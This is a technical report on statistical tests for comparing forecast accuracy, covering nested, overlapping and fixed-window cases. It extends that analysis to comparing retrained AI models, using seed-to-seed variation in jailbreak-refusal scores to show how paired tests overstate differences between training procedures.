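An adjusted test can reject in favour of the model with the less accurate forecasts. Clark and West compared two models of US economic growth over 80 quarters. One used only the previous quarter's growth, and the other added an index of economic activity. With rolling windows, the smaller model had a mean squared error of 3.89 and the larger one 3.93. The adjustment subtracted about 1 from the larger model's figure, which produced a t-statistic of 2.07 and a clear rejection in favour of the larger model. This is good evidence that the index contains information about growth, but it gives a forecaster with the same amount of data no reason to switch models.

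The adjustment is designed for nested models. Two models can also overlap, meaning that they use different predictors but only the shared ones, if any, have predictive value. If one model forecasts inflation from oil prices and another from wages, and neither predictor helps, their ideal forecasts are the same and the variance is again zero. The user doesn't know in advance whether the models overlap in this way.

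Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, deal with this by adding artificial noise. A computer draws standard normal numbers ε_1, …, ε_P, and the test statistic becomes

[√P · d̄ + η · Σε_t/√P] / √[ω̂² + η² · Σε_t²/P]

where ω̂² is the estimated long-run variance from the Diebold-Mariano test. The data determine the constant η, which shrinks as the samples grow. If the models really differ, ω̂² stays well above zero and the noise hardly matters in a large sample. If they overlap, the real variation vanishes faster than the noise does, and the noise is normal by construction. Normal critical values therefore work in both cases.

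In their simulations at a nominal 5%, with R and P between 100 and 300, the standard test with autocovariances had an actual size as low as 1.4% for overlapping models and between 6.4% and 8.9% for distinct ones. The new test stayed between 3.9% and 5.5% for overlapping models and between 5.8% and 7.3% for distinct ones, but it has less power, which fell from 94.8% to 77.5% at R = P = 100. Corradi and colleagues also acknowledge that when models overlap, the result depends on the artificial noise, so if many researchers tested the same data with their own random draws, about 5% of them would reject.

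### Diebold's objection

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) argues that his test was meant to compare forecasts, not models, and that much of this literature addresses a different question. The test assumes only that the loss differentials are stationary, which the user can check by plotting them and examining their autocorrelations. If the hypothesis is about a model's ideal parameters, the user also has to know whether the models are nested, how the forecaster estimated them, which window the forecaster used and how P compares with R. Diebold concedes that he and Mariano were partly responsible for the focus on models, because their original paper briefly speculated about comparing them.

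For comparing models, he recommends methods that use the whole sample, since holding back data for evaluation wastes information. The 1999 simulations support him. With R = 100, P = 40 and a second variable that mattered, a standard full-sample test detected it 83.9% of the time and the Diebold-Mariano test 43.1%, even after Clark and McCracken had adjusted both to the same actual size. He still finds simulated forecasts useful for learning when a model does well, for example in recessions but not in expansions.

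Diebold's distinction is also useful outside economics, including for comparing AI models. A developer with two finished models and their graded answers has something like two sets of forecasts. The developer needs a theory of estimation only to make claims that go beyond those two models.

In *Comment*, one of several replies published with the article in 2015, Hansen and Timmermann defend tests on held-out data as a protection against data mining, the practice of trying many models and reporting the best. Suppose a model has k useless predictors and the noise has a variance of 1. On average, its sum of squared errors is k lower than the true model's in the data used for fitting and k higher in a fresh sample of the same size. This extra error in fresh data makes the test reject too rarely, but it also makes data mining less likely to produce a false improvement.

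In one simulation, a researcher with 50 observations tries every combination of k predictors from a pool of useless ones and keeps the best. The researcher claims success if that model beats the true one by a margin that a single model would reach 5% of the time in the fitting data. With a pool of 25 predictors, the chance of a false success in the fitting data was above 70% for every k from 1 to 4. On fresh data with k = 4, the chance reached 5% only when the pool had 20 predictors, which gives 4,845 possible models.

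This protection depends on using ordinary critical values. The Clark-West adjustment weakens it by removing the handicap. Trying different dates for splitting the sample can also raise a 5% rejection rate above 20%, according to earlier work by Hansen and Timmermann.

The two sides disagree less than the title of Diebold's article suggests. Hansen and Timmermann accept that the test has little power to show that a predictor's ideal coefficient differs from zero. They defend using it to judge how accurately a model forecasts with the data available at the time. For that purpose, the relevant loss is the one at the estimated parameters.

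## Does the Giacomini-White test hold its size with fixed and rolling estimation windows?

The Giacomini-White test compares forecasts with their estimation error included. The test stays fairly close to its nominal size if the forecaster re-estimates on a rolling window and the data are well behaved. But if the forecaster estimates only once, the version that tests average accuracy rejects a true null hypothesis more and more often as data accumulate. A stricter, conditional version avoids this problem, but its null hypothesis is seldom true.

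### Comparing methods instead of models

Giacomini and White wanted to compare forecasting methods, whereas West's theory compares models at ideal parameter values. A method includes the model, how the forecaster estimates it and the stretch of data used.

Large-sample theory usually lets the estimation sample grow, so that estimation error disappears in the limit. Giacomini and White instead put an upper limit on R, the number of observations used for estimation, and let only P, the number of forecasts, grow. For example, a forecaster might always use the latest 60 months of data, however many forecasts they make. Giacomini and White thought this limit was realistic because economic relationships change and old data can be misleading.

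The limit on R solves the problem of nested models. In the exchange-rate example, one forecaster predicts zero change and the other predicts ȳ, the average change over the past R months. Even if the true mean is zero, ȳ keeps a variance of σ²/R, so the two forecasts still differ and the loss differential keeps a positive variance. The forecaster can also use Bayesian or nonparametric estimators, which West's theory excludes, because the theory no longer requires a known rate of convergence for the estimates.

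But the limit also changes which data satisfy the null hypothesis. The two forecasts have the same expected squared error when μ² = σ²/R, not when μ = 0. With σ = 1, that means a true mean of ±0.2 when R = 25 and ±0.1 when R = 100. A forecaster who changes the window length therefore also changes the hypothesis being tested.

### Two null hypotheses and two statistics

Write d_{t+1} for the loss differential of forecasts made at date t for the next period. The unconditional null hypothesis is

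E(d_{t+1}) = 0

where the expectation averages over everything random, including the data used for estimation. The conditional null hypothesis is

E(d_{t+1} | F_t) = 0 at every date t

where F_t is the information available at date t, including the estimates themselves. It means that nobody who knows F_t can predict which forecast will be more accurate next time.

For the unconditional hypothesis, Giacomini and White use the same statistic as the Diebold-Mariano test, √P · d̄ / ω̂, where ω̂² estimates the long-run variance. They changed the hypothesis and the theory behind the critical values.

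The conditional hypothesis allows a test that looks for predictable differences. The user chooses q instruments, which are variables known at date t, and collects them in a vector z_t. Common choices are a constant and the latest loss differential, and a recession indicator would also qualify. If the null hypothesis is true, the product z_t d_{t+1} has a mean of zero for every instrument. Let m̄ be the average of these products over the P forecasts. The Wald statistic is

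Q = P · m̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ m̄

where Ω̂ estimates the variance of the products. One step ahead, the null hypothesis rules out serial correlation, so Ω̂ is simply the average of d²_{t+1} z_t z_t′. For forecasts h steps ahead, it includes autocovariances up to lag h − 1. In a large sample, Q has a chi-square distribution with q degrees of freedom, and the 5% critical value is 3.84 for one instrument and 5.99 for two. If the only instrument is a constant, Q is the square of the t-statistic.

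A test whose instruments omit a recession indicator may miss a model that does better only in recessions, but each irrelevant instrument reduces power. After a rejection, the user can regress past loss differentials on the instruments and pick the method with the lower predicted loss for the coming period.

### Why a fixed window breaks the test of average accuracy

Giacomini and White's published theory covered both rolling windows and fixed ones, where the forecaster estimates the parameters once and never updates them. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, showed with a counterexample that the unconditional test fails for fixed windows because its statistic grows without limit under the null hypothesis instead of approaching a normal distribution.

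The exchange-rate example is enough to show this. Let y_t = μ + ε_t, where the shocks ε_t are independent with variance σ², and let ē be the average shock in the estimation window, so that ȳ = μ + ē. With positive values in favour of the estimated mean, the differential is

d_t = y_t² − (y_t − ȳ)² = 2ȳε_t + (μ² − ē²)

The first term is noise that averages out over the evaluation months. The second is a constant, because the forecaster estimates ȳ only once. Over many hypothetical estimation samples, this constant averages zero, since ē² has mean σ²/R, which equals μ² under the null hypothesis. But the forecaster has only one estimation sample, and the constant for that sample is almost certainly not zero.

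Suppose R = 25, σ = 1 and μ = 0.2, so the null hypothesis is true, and the average shock in the window is 0.1. Then ȳ is 0.3, the constant is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Apart from chance variation, the t-statistic therefore grows as about 0.05√P and passes 1.96 near P = 1,540. If the average shock were 0.3 instead, the constant would be −0.05 and the test would eventually reject in favour of the zero forecast.

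The same algebra gives the size for any P and R. The constant divided by the standard deviation of the noise is (μ − ē)/(2σ), apart from its sign. Substituting μ = σ/√R and writing W for ē in units of its own standard deviation, the statistic behaves like

Z + ½√(P/R) · (1 − W)

again apart from its sign, where Z and W are independent and standard normal if the shocks are normal. This sum has a mean of a = ½√(P/R) and a variance of 1 + a². When P is a tenth of R, a two-sided test at 5% has an actual size of 5.6%. When P equals R, the size is 11%, and it approaches 100% as P/R grows.

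McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence*, simulated this example 5,000 times for each combination of P and R. The table shows how often the test rejected the true null hypothesis for one-step-ahead forecasts.

| Fixed window | P = 25 | P = 75 | P = 125 | P = 175 | P = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 25 | 15% | 24% | 33% | 39% | 70% |
| R = 75 | 11% | 13% | 17% | 19% | 51% |
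| R = 125 | 10% | 10% | 13% | 14% | 40% |
| R = 175 | 9% | 10% | 11% | 12% | 34% |

For P = 1,000, the formula gives 70%, 51%, 40% and 33%, which almost exactly match the simulated rates. In the smaller samples, the simulated rates are a few points higher, mostly because the variance estimate is noisy.

Giacomini and White relied on a result that White and Ian Domowitz had proved in 1984. It concerns "mixing" data, in which observations far apart in time are nearly independent. If a series is mixing, so is any series computed from a fixed number of its recent values. With a rolling window, the differential depends only on the last R + 1 observations, so the result applies. With a fixed window, the differential depends on the newest observation and on the first R, which recede further into the past with every forecast. McCracken suspects that Giacomini and White misread a condition in the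 1984 result.

The counterexample also shows that stationary loss differentials are not enough for the test, contrary to Diebold's claim. Across repeated estimation samples, the differentials in this example are stationary. Their mean is zero, their variance is constant, and with normal shocks the correlation between any two is 1/(4R + 1), or about 1% for R = 25. This correlation is the same whether the two are one month apart or a thousand, so with 1,000 forecasts it makes the variance of the average about eleven times what the usual formula gives.

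Plotting the differentials and checking their autocorrelations, as Diebold advises, would not reveal the problem. Within a single estimation sample, the constant is part of the sample average, and the remainder, 2ȳε_t, is independent from month to month. Neither a better estimate of the long-run variance nor the fixed-smoothing critical values can repair the test, because the data contain only one draw of ē and so hold no information on how much ē varies.

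Few economists run into this problem in practice, because few use fixed windows. In a discussion of McCracken's simulations, Shin (2019) looked at 50 articles from one year of the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Twenty reported a Diebold-Mariano-type statistic, and of those, one used a fixed window, eight used rolling windows and eleven used expanding windows.

### Rolling windows

With a rolling window the forecaster re-estimates the mean every month, so ȳ and ē get a date:

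d_{t+1} = 2ȳ_t ε_{t+1} + (μ² − ē_t²)

The last term now changes over time and averages out, which restores the normal distribution in large samples. But it changes slowly, because the windows for two forecasts j months apart share R − j observations. As a result, ē_t and ē_{t+j} stay correlated until j reaches R, and the loss differentials are serially correlated up to lag R − 1, even though the forecasts are only one step ahead. The usual rule for one-step forecasts in the Diebold-Mariano test is to include no autocovariances.

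The correlation has two sources that pull in opposite directions. Overlapping windows make neighbouring values of ē² similar, which produces positive correlation. But each new shock also enters the window after its own forecast. If ȳ_t and ē_t are both positive, a positive shock favours the mean forecast this month and then pushes later estimates further from the truth. With normal shocks the second effect is stronger, and the autocovariance at lag j works out as

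γ_j = −(2σ⁴/R²)(1 − j²/R²)

For R = 25, each of the 24 correlations is at most 1% in absolute value, but together they reduce the long-run variance by about a third. A test that ignores them uses too large a standard error, so its actual size in a large sample is a little under 2%.

McCracken estimated the long-run variance with Bartlett weights and a bandwidth that grew slowly with P. For forecasts one step ahead, the actual size was between 3% and 9%, higher at P = 25 and lower at P = 1,000. At longer horizons the errors also overlap, and the size for forecasts twelve steps ahead reached 20% at P = 25 but fell to between 5% and 7% at P = 1,000. He also tried including all the autocovariances up to lag R − 1, which improved the size in large samples but worsened it in small ones, where the extra estimates are mostly noise. With 25 forecasts and a window of 75, most of those autocovariances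 can't be estimated at all.

Skewed shocks distort the test's size much more than normal ones. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, simulated the same comparison with shocks that are usually small and positive but occasionally large and negative. A large negative shock makes the mean forecast wrong in the month it happens, then distorts every later forecast until it leaves the estimation window. Bad months for the mean forecast therefore cluster, the autocorrelation turns positive, and the test rejects too often.

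The next table gives the rejection rates at a nominal 5% level for a window of ten observations. Ibragimov and Müller's block test splits the differentials into a few long blocks (two here) and runs a t-test on the block averages.

| Skewness of the shocks | Forecasts | No autocovariances | Bartlett weights | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Mild | 20,000 | 6% | 5% | 5% |
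| Strong | 100 | 17% | 16% | 5% |
| Strong | 20,000 | 21% | 8% | 5% |
| Extreme | 100 | 42% | 38% | 9% |
| Extreme | 20,000 | 56% | 22% | 6% |

The block test holds its size well because it doesn't require estimating individual autocovariances. But a t-test on two numbers has one degree of freedom and a critical value of 12.7, so it must have little power unless the difference in accuracy is large. The block test would not help with a fixed window either, because every block would contain the same constant.

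Shin replied to McCracken that other methods of inference, such as fixed-smoothing critical values and t-tests on block averages, would remove most of the distortions in his simulations, even without an accurate estimate of the long-run variance. This is plausible for rolling windows, because Coroneo and Iacone derived their fixed-smoothing critical values within Giacomini and White's framework, where estimation error never vanishes.

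Expanding windows, the most common choice in Shin's count, fall outside the theory because R has no upper limit. Zhu and Timmermann give an example in which the outcome is pure noise with a variance of 1. One forecaster predicts the average of all t past observations, and the other predicts 1/√t. Both have an expected squared error of 1 + 1/t at every date, so the unconditional null hypothesis is true. In a very large sample, a nominal 5% test without autocovariances rejects 25% of the time if the forecasts start after the first twentieth of the data, 16% if they start halfway through, and 7% if only the last tenth remains. The test rejects too often because the running average changes so slowly that its errors persist for a large part of any evaluation sample.

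An outsider often doesn't know which window a forecaster used. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, propose a test for this situation. It computes the average differential over many short stretches of the evaluation sample and rejects if the largest is too far from zero, using a critical value that allows for the number of stretches. Estimation error matters less over a short stretch because the noise is larger relative to it. In the fixed-window example above, the constant shifts a 25-month average by a quarter of its standard error and a 1,000-month average by 1.6 standard errors. When the test was applied to a survey of professional forecasters in the US, the results showed that the forecasters beat simple statistical methods mainly during recessions. However, the null hypothesis concerns ideal parameters, so the test compares models, as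 West's does, rather than methods, as Giacomini and White's does.

### What conditioning changes

The fixed-window failure comes from averaging over estimation samples that the forecaster never sees. The conditional null hypothesis doesn't do this. F_t contains the estimation sample, so the expected differential has to be zero given the estimate that the forecaster actually obtained. In the exchange-rate example with a fixed window, the expected differential given ȳ is

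E(d_{t+1} | ȳ) = ȳ(2μ − ȳ)

With ȳ = 0.3 and μ = 0.2, this is 0.03, so the conditional null hypothesis is false. A rejection at P = 1,540 is therefore correct if the question is whether the number 0.3 is as accurate a forecast as zero, but it is an error if the question is whether estimating a mean from 25 months is, on average, as accurate as predicting zero. The forecasts 0.3 and zero would be equally accurate only if μ were 0.15, halfway between them. The constant would then be zero and the statistic would behave normally.

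McCracken's simulations confirm this. He generated data in which, after the estimation period, the true mean was exactly half the estimated mean. With a fixed window and one-step forecasts, the t-test rejected 5% to 7% of the time in the smaller samples and 5% at P = 1,000.

He then studied rolling windows in more detail in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power* (McCracken, 2020). The table combines the R = 75 results from both sets of simulations. The Wald test uses a constant and the most recent available loss differential as instruments.

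| Rolling window, R = 75 | P = 25 | P = 75 | P = 125 | P = 175 | P = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, 1 step | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| Unconditional, 12 steps | 19% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Conditional t-test, 1 step | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Conditional t-test, 12 steps | 17% | 11% | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Conditional Wald test, 1 step | 11% | 8% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Conditional Wald test, 12 steps | 40% | 16% | 13% | 12% | 8% |

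The 40% is partly due to the small number of usable observations. At twelve steps ahead, the latest known differential is twelve periods old, so a sample of 25 forecasts leaves 13 observations. The test has to estimate the long-run variances of two products and the covariance between them from these 13. McCracken's choice of Bartlett weights also contributes to the distortion. Shin points out that Giacomini and White recommended counting the autocovariances up to lag h − 1 in full, while Bartlett weights shrink them.

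Even in large samples, the Wald test can reject too often if it uses the wrong variance formula. In the rolling example, the differential under the null hypothesis is 2ȳ_t ε_{t+1}, whose variance is large when ȳ_t is far from zero. The previous differential, which serves as an instrument, also tends to be large at those times. When McCracken used a variance formula that ignores this connection, the actual size was between 16% and 19% with 1,000 one-step forecasts. With the correct formula, it was 5%. Giacomini and White's 2003 working paper offers a shortcut for cases where the variance is constant, a simple regression of the differentials on the instruments, but constant variance is a risky assumption when comparing estimated forecasts.

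### Can the conditional null hypothesis be true?

Under squared error, the loss differential of any two forecasts f_1 and f_2 factors into

(y − f_1)² − (y − f_2)² = (f_2 − f_1)(2y − f_1 − f_2)

Both forecasts are known at date t. If they differ, the expected value of this product is zero only if the expected outcome equals (f_1 + f_2)/2. The conditional null hypothesis therefore requires the best possible forecast to lie exactly halfway between the two forecasts whenever they differ.

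Giacomini and White knew this and used it to build the simulations in their 2003 paper. They took two forecasts based on real US inflation data and generated artificial outcomes by adding noise to the midpoint between them. The test had about the right size, though it tended to reject slightly too rarely. But the forecasts did not come from models estimated on the artificial outcomes, so the simulations did not show whether the null hypothesis can ever hold when a model is estimated on the same series it forecasts.

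McCracken found an example in which the hypothesis holds, but it is a very odd one. For a rolling window, each outcome has to equal half the average of the previous R outcomes plus noise, where R is the forecaster's window length. If the data are generated with R equal to 25 months, the hypothesis is false for a forecaster who uses 24. McCracken could not find an example for a broader class of regression models.

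He also gives an example in which research teams at three banks forecast monthly US inflation. Under the conditional null hypothesis for Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan, expected inflation is always the average of their two forecasts. If the hypothesis also holds for Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, then J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs must publish identical forecasts every month. The unconditional hypothesis doesn't require this, since any number of teams can be equally accurate on average.

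Zhu and Timmermann found a further obstacle with rolling windows. The forecasts use only the last m observations, so their midpoint does too. If older observations still help to predict the outcome, the midpoint can't be the best forecast, and the null hypothesis must be false whatever the estimation method. The null is therefore false for moving-average models, in which past shocks affect the present, and for many other standard models of economic data. Even where only a few recent values matter, the null requires the midpoint to equal the true expectation with no estimation error, although the window never grows.

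In the first version of their paper, from June 2020, Zhu and Timmermann concluded that the hypothesis "cannot be valid" with rolling windows. In the later version, they say only that the condition fails in many situations, and they include two examples, suggested by a referee, in which the hypothesis holds. In one, the outcome depends on the averages of two predictors over the last m periods, each with a weight of one half, and each forecaster uses one of the averages with a weight of one. This is possible but very unlikely in real data.

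McCracken's simulations weaken one possible defence of the test, that almost every exact null hypothesis is false and tests are useful because they detect the violations that matter. He accepts that the hypothesis may reasonably not hold, but then the test should have high power, and in his simulations it seldom did. When he generated data for a window of 75 and the forecaster used 25, the one-step conditional t-test rejected 7% of the time with 25 forecasts, 15% with 175 and 49% with 1,000. With the windows reversed, it rejected only 7% of the time even with 1,000 forecasts.

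The Wald test was much better than the t-test at detecting one kind of violation. McCracken generated data that satisfied the null hypothesis three steps ahead and then compared one-step forecasts. With R = 25 and P = 75, the Wald test rejected in 78% of runs and the t-test in 13%. The differentials were strongly autocorrelated, and the Wald test detected the autocorrelation because its instruments included the previous differential.

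Zhu and Timmermann suggest testing the midpoint directly, by checking whether its forecast errors are predictable. They compared a constant forecast of US inflation with one based on the previous four months, using ten-year rolling windows and data from 1947 to 2022. With the midpoint's previous error as the instrument, they got a Giacomini-White statistic of 1.45, which is not significant, and 4.56 for their own test. Both tests have the same null hypothesis under squared error. The larger value is strong evidence against that hypothesis, but it shows only that a better forecast than the midpoint exists, not which of the two competitors is more accurate.

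McCracken thanks Giacomini for comments on his later paper, but she does not appear to have published a reply. Shin accepts that the hypothesis is very restrictive and proposes testing a weaker one with the same instruments. The user regresses the differentials on a constant and, say, a recession indicator, and tests whether both coefficients are zero. This requires only that the methods be equally accurate on average in recessions and in expansions, not at every date. Because the weaker hypothesis allows serial correlation at any lag, the standard errors must account for it even for one-step-ahead forecasts.

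Conditioning on less information also weakens the null hypothesis. Zhu and Timmermann's criticism applies when F_t contains all past data, which Giacomini and White did not require. If the user conditions only on the estimation sample of a fixed window, the null hypothesis is that two fitted forecasting rules have the same expected loss on new data. This is a single condition instead of one for every date, and it doesn't require the outcomes to follow the forecaster's estimates. If the new observations are independent draws, the ordinary standard error is also correct. The result then applies to those two rules and not to the methods that produced them. The same distinction applies between a trained AI model and its training procedure.

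## Do the same distortions arise when a retrained AI model is compared with its predecessor?

One of these distortions arises when a developer trains each version once and tests it on many prompts. The developer is then in the same position as a forecaster with a fixed estimation window. The usual paired tests are sound for claims about the two trained models, but they reject a true null hypothesis too often when the claim is about the procedures that produced those models, and adding prompts makes this worse.

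### Two hypotheses for the same scores

A training procedure consists of the data, code and settings that produce a model. Running it twice gives two different models, because training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, usually determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data.

Let δ be the successor's expected loss minus the predecessor's, where each expectation averages over all the prompts that the benchmark represents. The two hypotheses are then

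Models: δ = 0

Procedures: E(δ) = 0

where E averages over repeated runs of both procedures.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, call the two questions CompareModel and CompareAlg. They point out that researchers often set out to answer one question but answer the other instead. For example, a paper might state that logistic regression performs well on a problem when the evidence is the held-out score of a single fitted model.

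The hypothesis about models is the right one for deciding whether to release a model, because users will get that specific model. But developers also make claims about training procedures when they blame a drop in safety on a change to the training data, publish a training method, or choose a recipe for their next, larger model.

Suppose a developer reruns an unchanged training procedure and compares the new model with the old one. The two procedures have equal expected accuracy by construction, but the two models almost certainly differ at least slightly in accuracy (δ ≠ 0). A test that correctly rejects equal accuracy between the models would therefore be a false positive if read as evidence that the procedures differ, and an engineer who looks for the cause in the training data won't find one.

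A fitted model is easy to test with held-out data, but an algorithm is much harder to test. Luo and Barber prove that any test that can run the algorithm an unlimited number of times but can't analyse its code has little power unless the available data are many times larger than one training set. Assuming that the algorithm is stable, meaning that small changes to the data hardly change the result, doesn't help unless it is so stable that every run gives practically the same model.

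Their result applies when each run draws a fresh training set. This report defines a procedure less demandingly, with the data as part of the procedure, so only the randomness in the run varies. A developer can produce more runs by paying for them. But this definition is too narrow for some claims. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that a family of models includes every setting of the hyperparameters (choices such as the learning rate), so changing only the seed produces a small and biased sample of the family.

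### The actual size for a claim about procedures

Let n be the number of prompts and s the standard deviation of the loss differential across prompts, for a given pair of models. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the average differential is SE = s/√n, and

d̄ = δ + noise with standard deviation SE

The paired test divides d̄ by SE. For a given pair of models, this ratio is approximately normal with mean δ/SE and variance 1. Under the hypothesis about models, δ is zero, so the test holds its nominal size. The conditional test of Giacomini and White also holds its size when the window is fixed.

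Under the hypothesis about procedures, δ varies from one pair of runs to the next. Write τ for its standard deviation, and suppose that it is normal with a mean of zero. The test statistic then has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 + τ²/SE², so

actual size = 2Φ(−1.96/√(1 + τ²/SE²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The actual size reaches 10% when τ is about 0.65 times the standard error and 17% when the two are equal.

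Adding prompts reduces SE but leaves τ unchanged, so τ/SE grows without limit, the number inside the brackets approaches zero, and the size approaches 2Φ(0) = 1. With enough prompts, the test is nearly certain to find a significant difference between two runs of the same procedure.

This is the same divergence that McCracken found for fixed windows, with δ in place of the constant that came from the single estimation sample. Over many hypothetical reruns, the differentials on any two prompts have a covariance of τ². With the values in the worked example below, their correlation is only about 1.5%, but over 1,000 prompts this makes the variance of the average differential about sixteen times what the usual formula gives. As with a fixed window, the developer can't detect this from the results alone.

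The size of τ has to be measured for AI models, because West's argument for ignoring estimation error may not apply to them. The argument is that estimation error hardly matters when the evaluation sample is small relative to the estimation sample. Language models meet that condition, since they learn from billions of words and are tested on a thousand or so prompts. But the argument also assumes that the estimates converge to a single ideal value as the data grow. Two neural networks trained on identical data with different seeds can end up with different parameters and different behaviour, and nothing guarantees that the gap shrinks in proportion to the training data.

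### A direct measurement outside safety

The econometric theorems are about time series, so extending them from forecasting to AI versions is an inference. The nearest direct measurement comes from a different kind of task. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained small neural networks to label words in text, such as the names of people and places. For each of seven tasks, they trained 100,000 networks with the same code and settings but different seeds, and split them randomly into two groups. They then compared networks from one group with networks from the other, using a bootstrap test on a shared test set at a nominal size of 5%.

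The difference was significant in 10.7% to 34.5% of the comparisons, depending on the task. The test worked correctly, because the networks did differ. But it would be a mistake to conclude that one approach was better, since both groups used the same approach.

The size formula can be checked with two other figures from their experiment, both of them differences in F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100. The first, c, is the average difference in comparisons with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, which is about the smallest statistically significant difference, or 1.96 × SE. The second, Δ, is the difference that 95% of the comparisons fall below. If the differences are normally distributed, Δ is 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²) and the formula becomes 2Φ(−1.96 × c/Δ).

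| Task | c | Δ | Size from the formula | Observed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (ACE 2005) | 0.65 | 1.21 | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 1.97 | 4.32 | 37.1% | 34.5% |
| Phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 19.1% | 18.4% |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 0.42 | 0.83 | 32.1% | 31.0% |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 0.78 | 1.61 | 34.2% | 33.2% |
| German names (GermEval 2014) | 0.60 | 1.12 | 29.4% | 26.8% |
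| Events (TempEval 3) | 1.19 | 1.48 | 11.5% | 10.7% |

The size predicted by the formula is within three percentage points of the observed size on every task. This supports the mechanism, although these networks are far smaller than language models and the tasks are unrelated to safety.

Training several models and keeping the best did not remove the problem when Reimers and Gurevych also tried it. They trained 50 networks on each side, chose the one with the highest score on a separate development set, and compared the two winners. The difference was still significant in 9.4% to 29.1% of the comparisons. Development scores predicted test scores poorly, with rank correlations between −0.02 and 0.42, so selection removed the worst networks but left much of the variation.

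### How much safety scores vary between runs

The most detailed evidence on safety comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). They started with one-billion-parameter language models that the research institute Ai2 had released after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The models covered 25 data recipes, which differed in their source texts and filters, with three pretraining runs per recipe. Chang and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They ran this stage twice from each pretrained model, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

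Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge model called WildGuard decided which responses were refusals. A model's mean vulnerability is the average share of responses that were not refusals. After a correction for the judge's errors, the variation in this score among the 150 models had three sources:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
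| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

About half of the variance came from chance in training rather than from the data, though the intervals are wide. In the judge's uncorrected scores, the standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points for the data recipe, 2.7 for the pretraining run and 2.1 for the post-training seed. The last two combine to 3.44 points, which is how far a single model typically falls from the average for its recipe. Randomness in the responses contributed only 0.15 points, so collecting more responses from each model would barely have reduced the variance.

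An error of 3.44 points is about as large as the real differences between recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons reversed the order given by the six-model averages. For recipes whose averages were at least two points apart, the share was still 14.8%. These reversals show how often single runs put two recipes in the wrong order, but they are not false rejections, since the recipes may really differ.

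Fixing the seed does not make pretraining repeatable. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, with the same starting parameters and the same order of data. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences were enough to separate the runs. In a shorter experiment, the parameters differed after the first training step. The researchers measured how often each prompt got past each model's refusals, then correlated these rates between models, correcting for noise in the responses. The correlation was about 0.985 for two models post-trained from the same pretraining run. For models from reruns of the same seed it was 0.844, only slightly higher than the 0.814 for models from different seeds.

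In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found similar variation after fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. They fine-tuned two models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on harmless question-and-answer data and repeated each run with five random seeds. Their harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the smaller model's score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

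On 440 prompts, a gap of nine points has a standard error of about 2.8 points even without pairing, so those two runs would differ significantly in a test. They were the highest and lowest of five, so the gap between them is larger than is typical. The range of five normal values is on average 2.3 times their standard deviation, so a nine-point range suggests a standard deviation near four points, close to the 3.44 points in the larger experiment. But this was the widest range among several settings, and it includes randomness in the responses.

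*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a comparable result on a capability benchmark, where reruns that differed only in seed varied by roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. If that factor refers to standard deviations, the size formula gives about 38% for a nominal 5% test.

### A worked example

The difference between two models' scores includes the random variation in both. If each score varies independently around its training procedure's average with a standard deviation of 3.44 points, then τ is √2 × 3.44, or 4.9 points. Assume also that s, the standard deviation of the loss differential across prompts, is 0.4. With pass/fail grading and nearly equal scores, the two models' verdicts then differ on about 16% of the prompts.

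With 100 prompts, the standard error is 4 points and the actual size is 21%. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the size rises to 62%. A developer who reran an unchanged procedure would then have a 31% chance of finding a significant deterioration and the same chance of finding a significant improvement. With 10,000 prompts, the size is 87%.

Many new versions share a pretrained model with their predecessor and differ only in post-training. The pretraining run then contributes nothing to the difference, and τ falls to √2 × 2.1, or 3.0 points. The table also includes the case where the pretrained model and post-training seed both stay the same. Chang and colleagues tested this case by repeating the post-training of twelve models with the work divided differently among the processors. Mean vulnerability changed by between −0.72 and +0.96 points, which corresponds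 to a τ of about 0.6.

| What the developer reruns | τ | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and post-training | 4.9 points | 21% | 62% | 87% |
| Post-training with a new order of examples | 3.0 points | 12% | 44% | 79% |
| Post-training with the same order of examples | 0.6 points | 5% | 7% | 26% |

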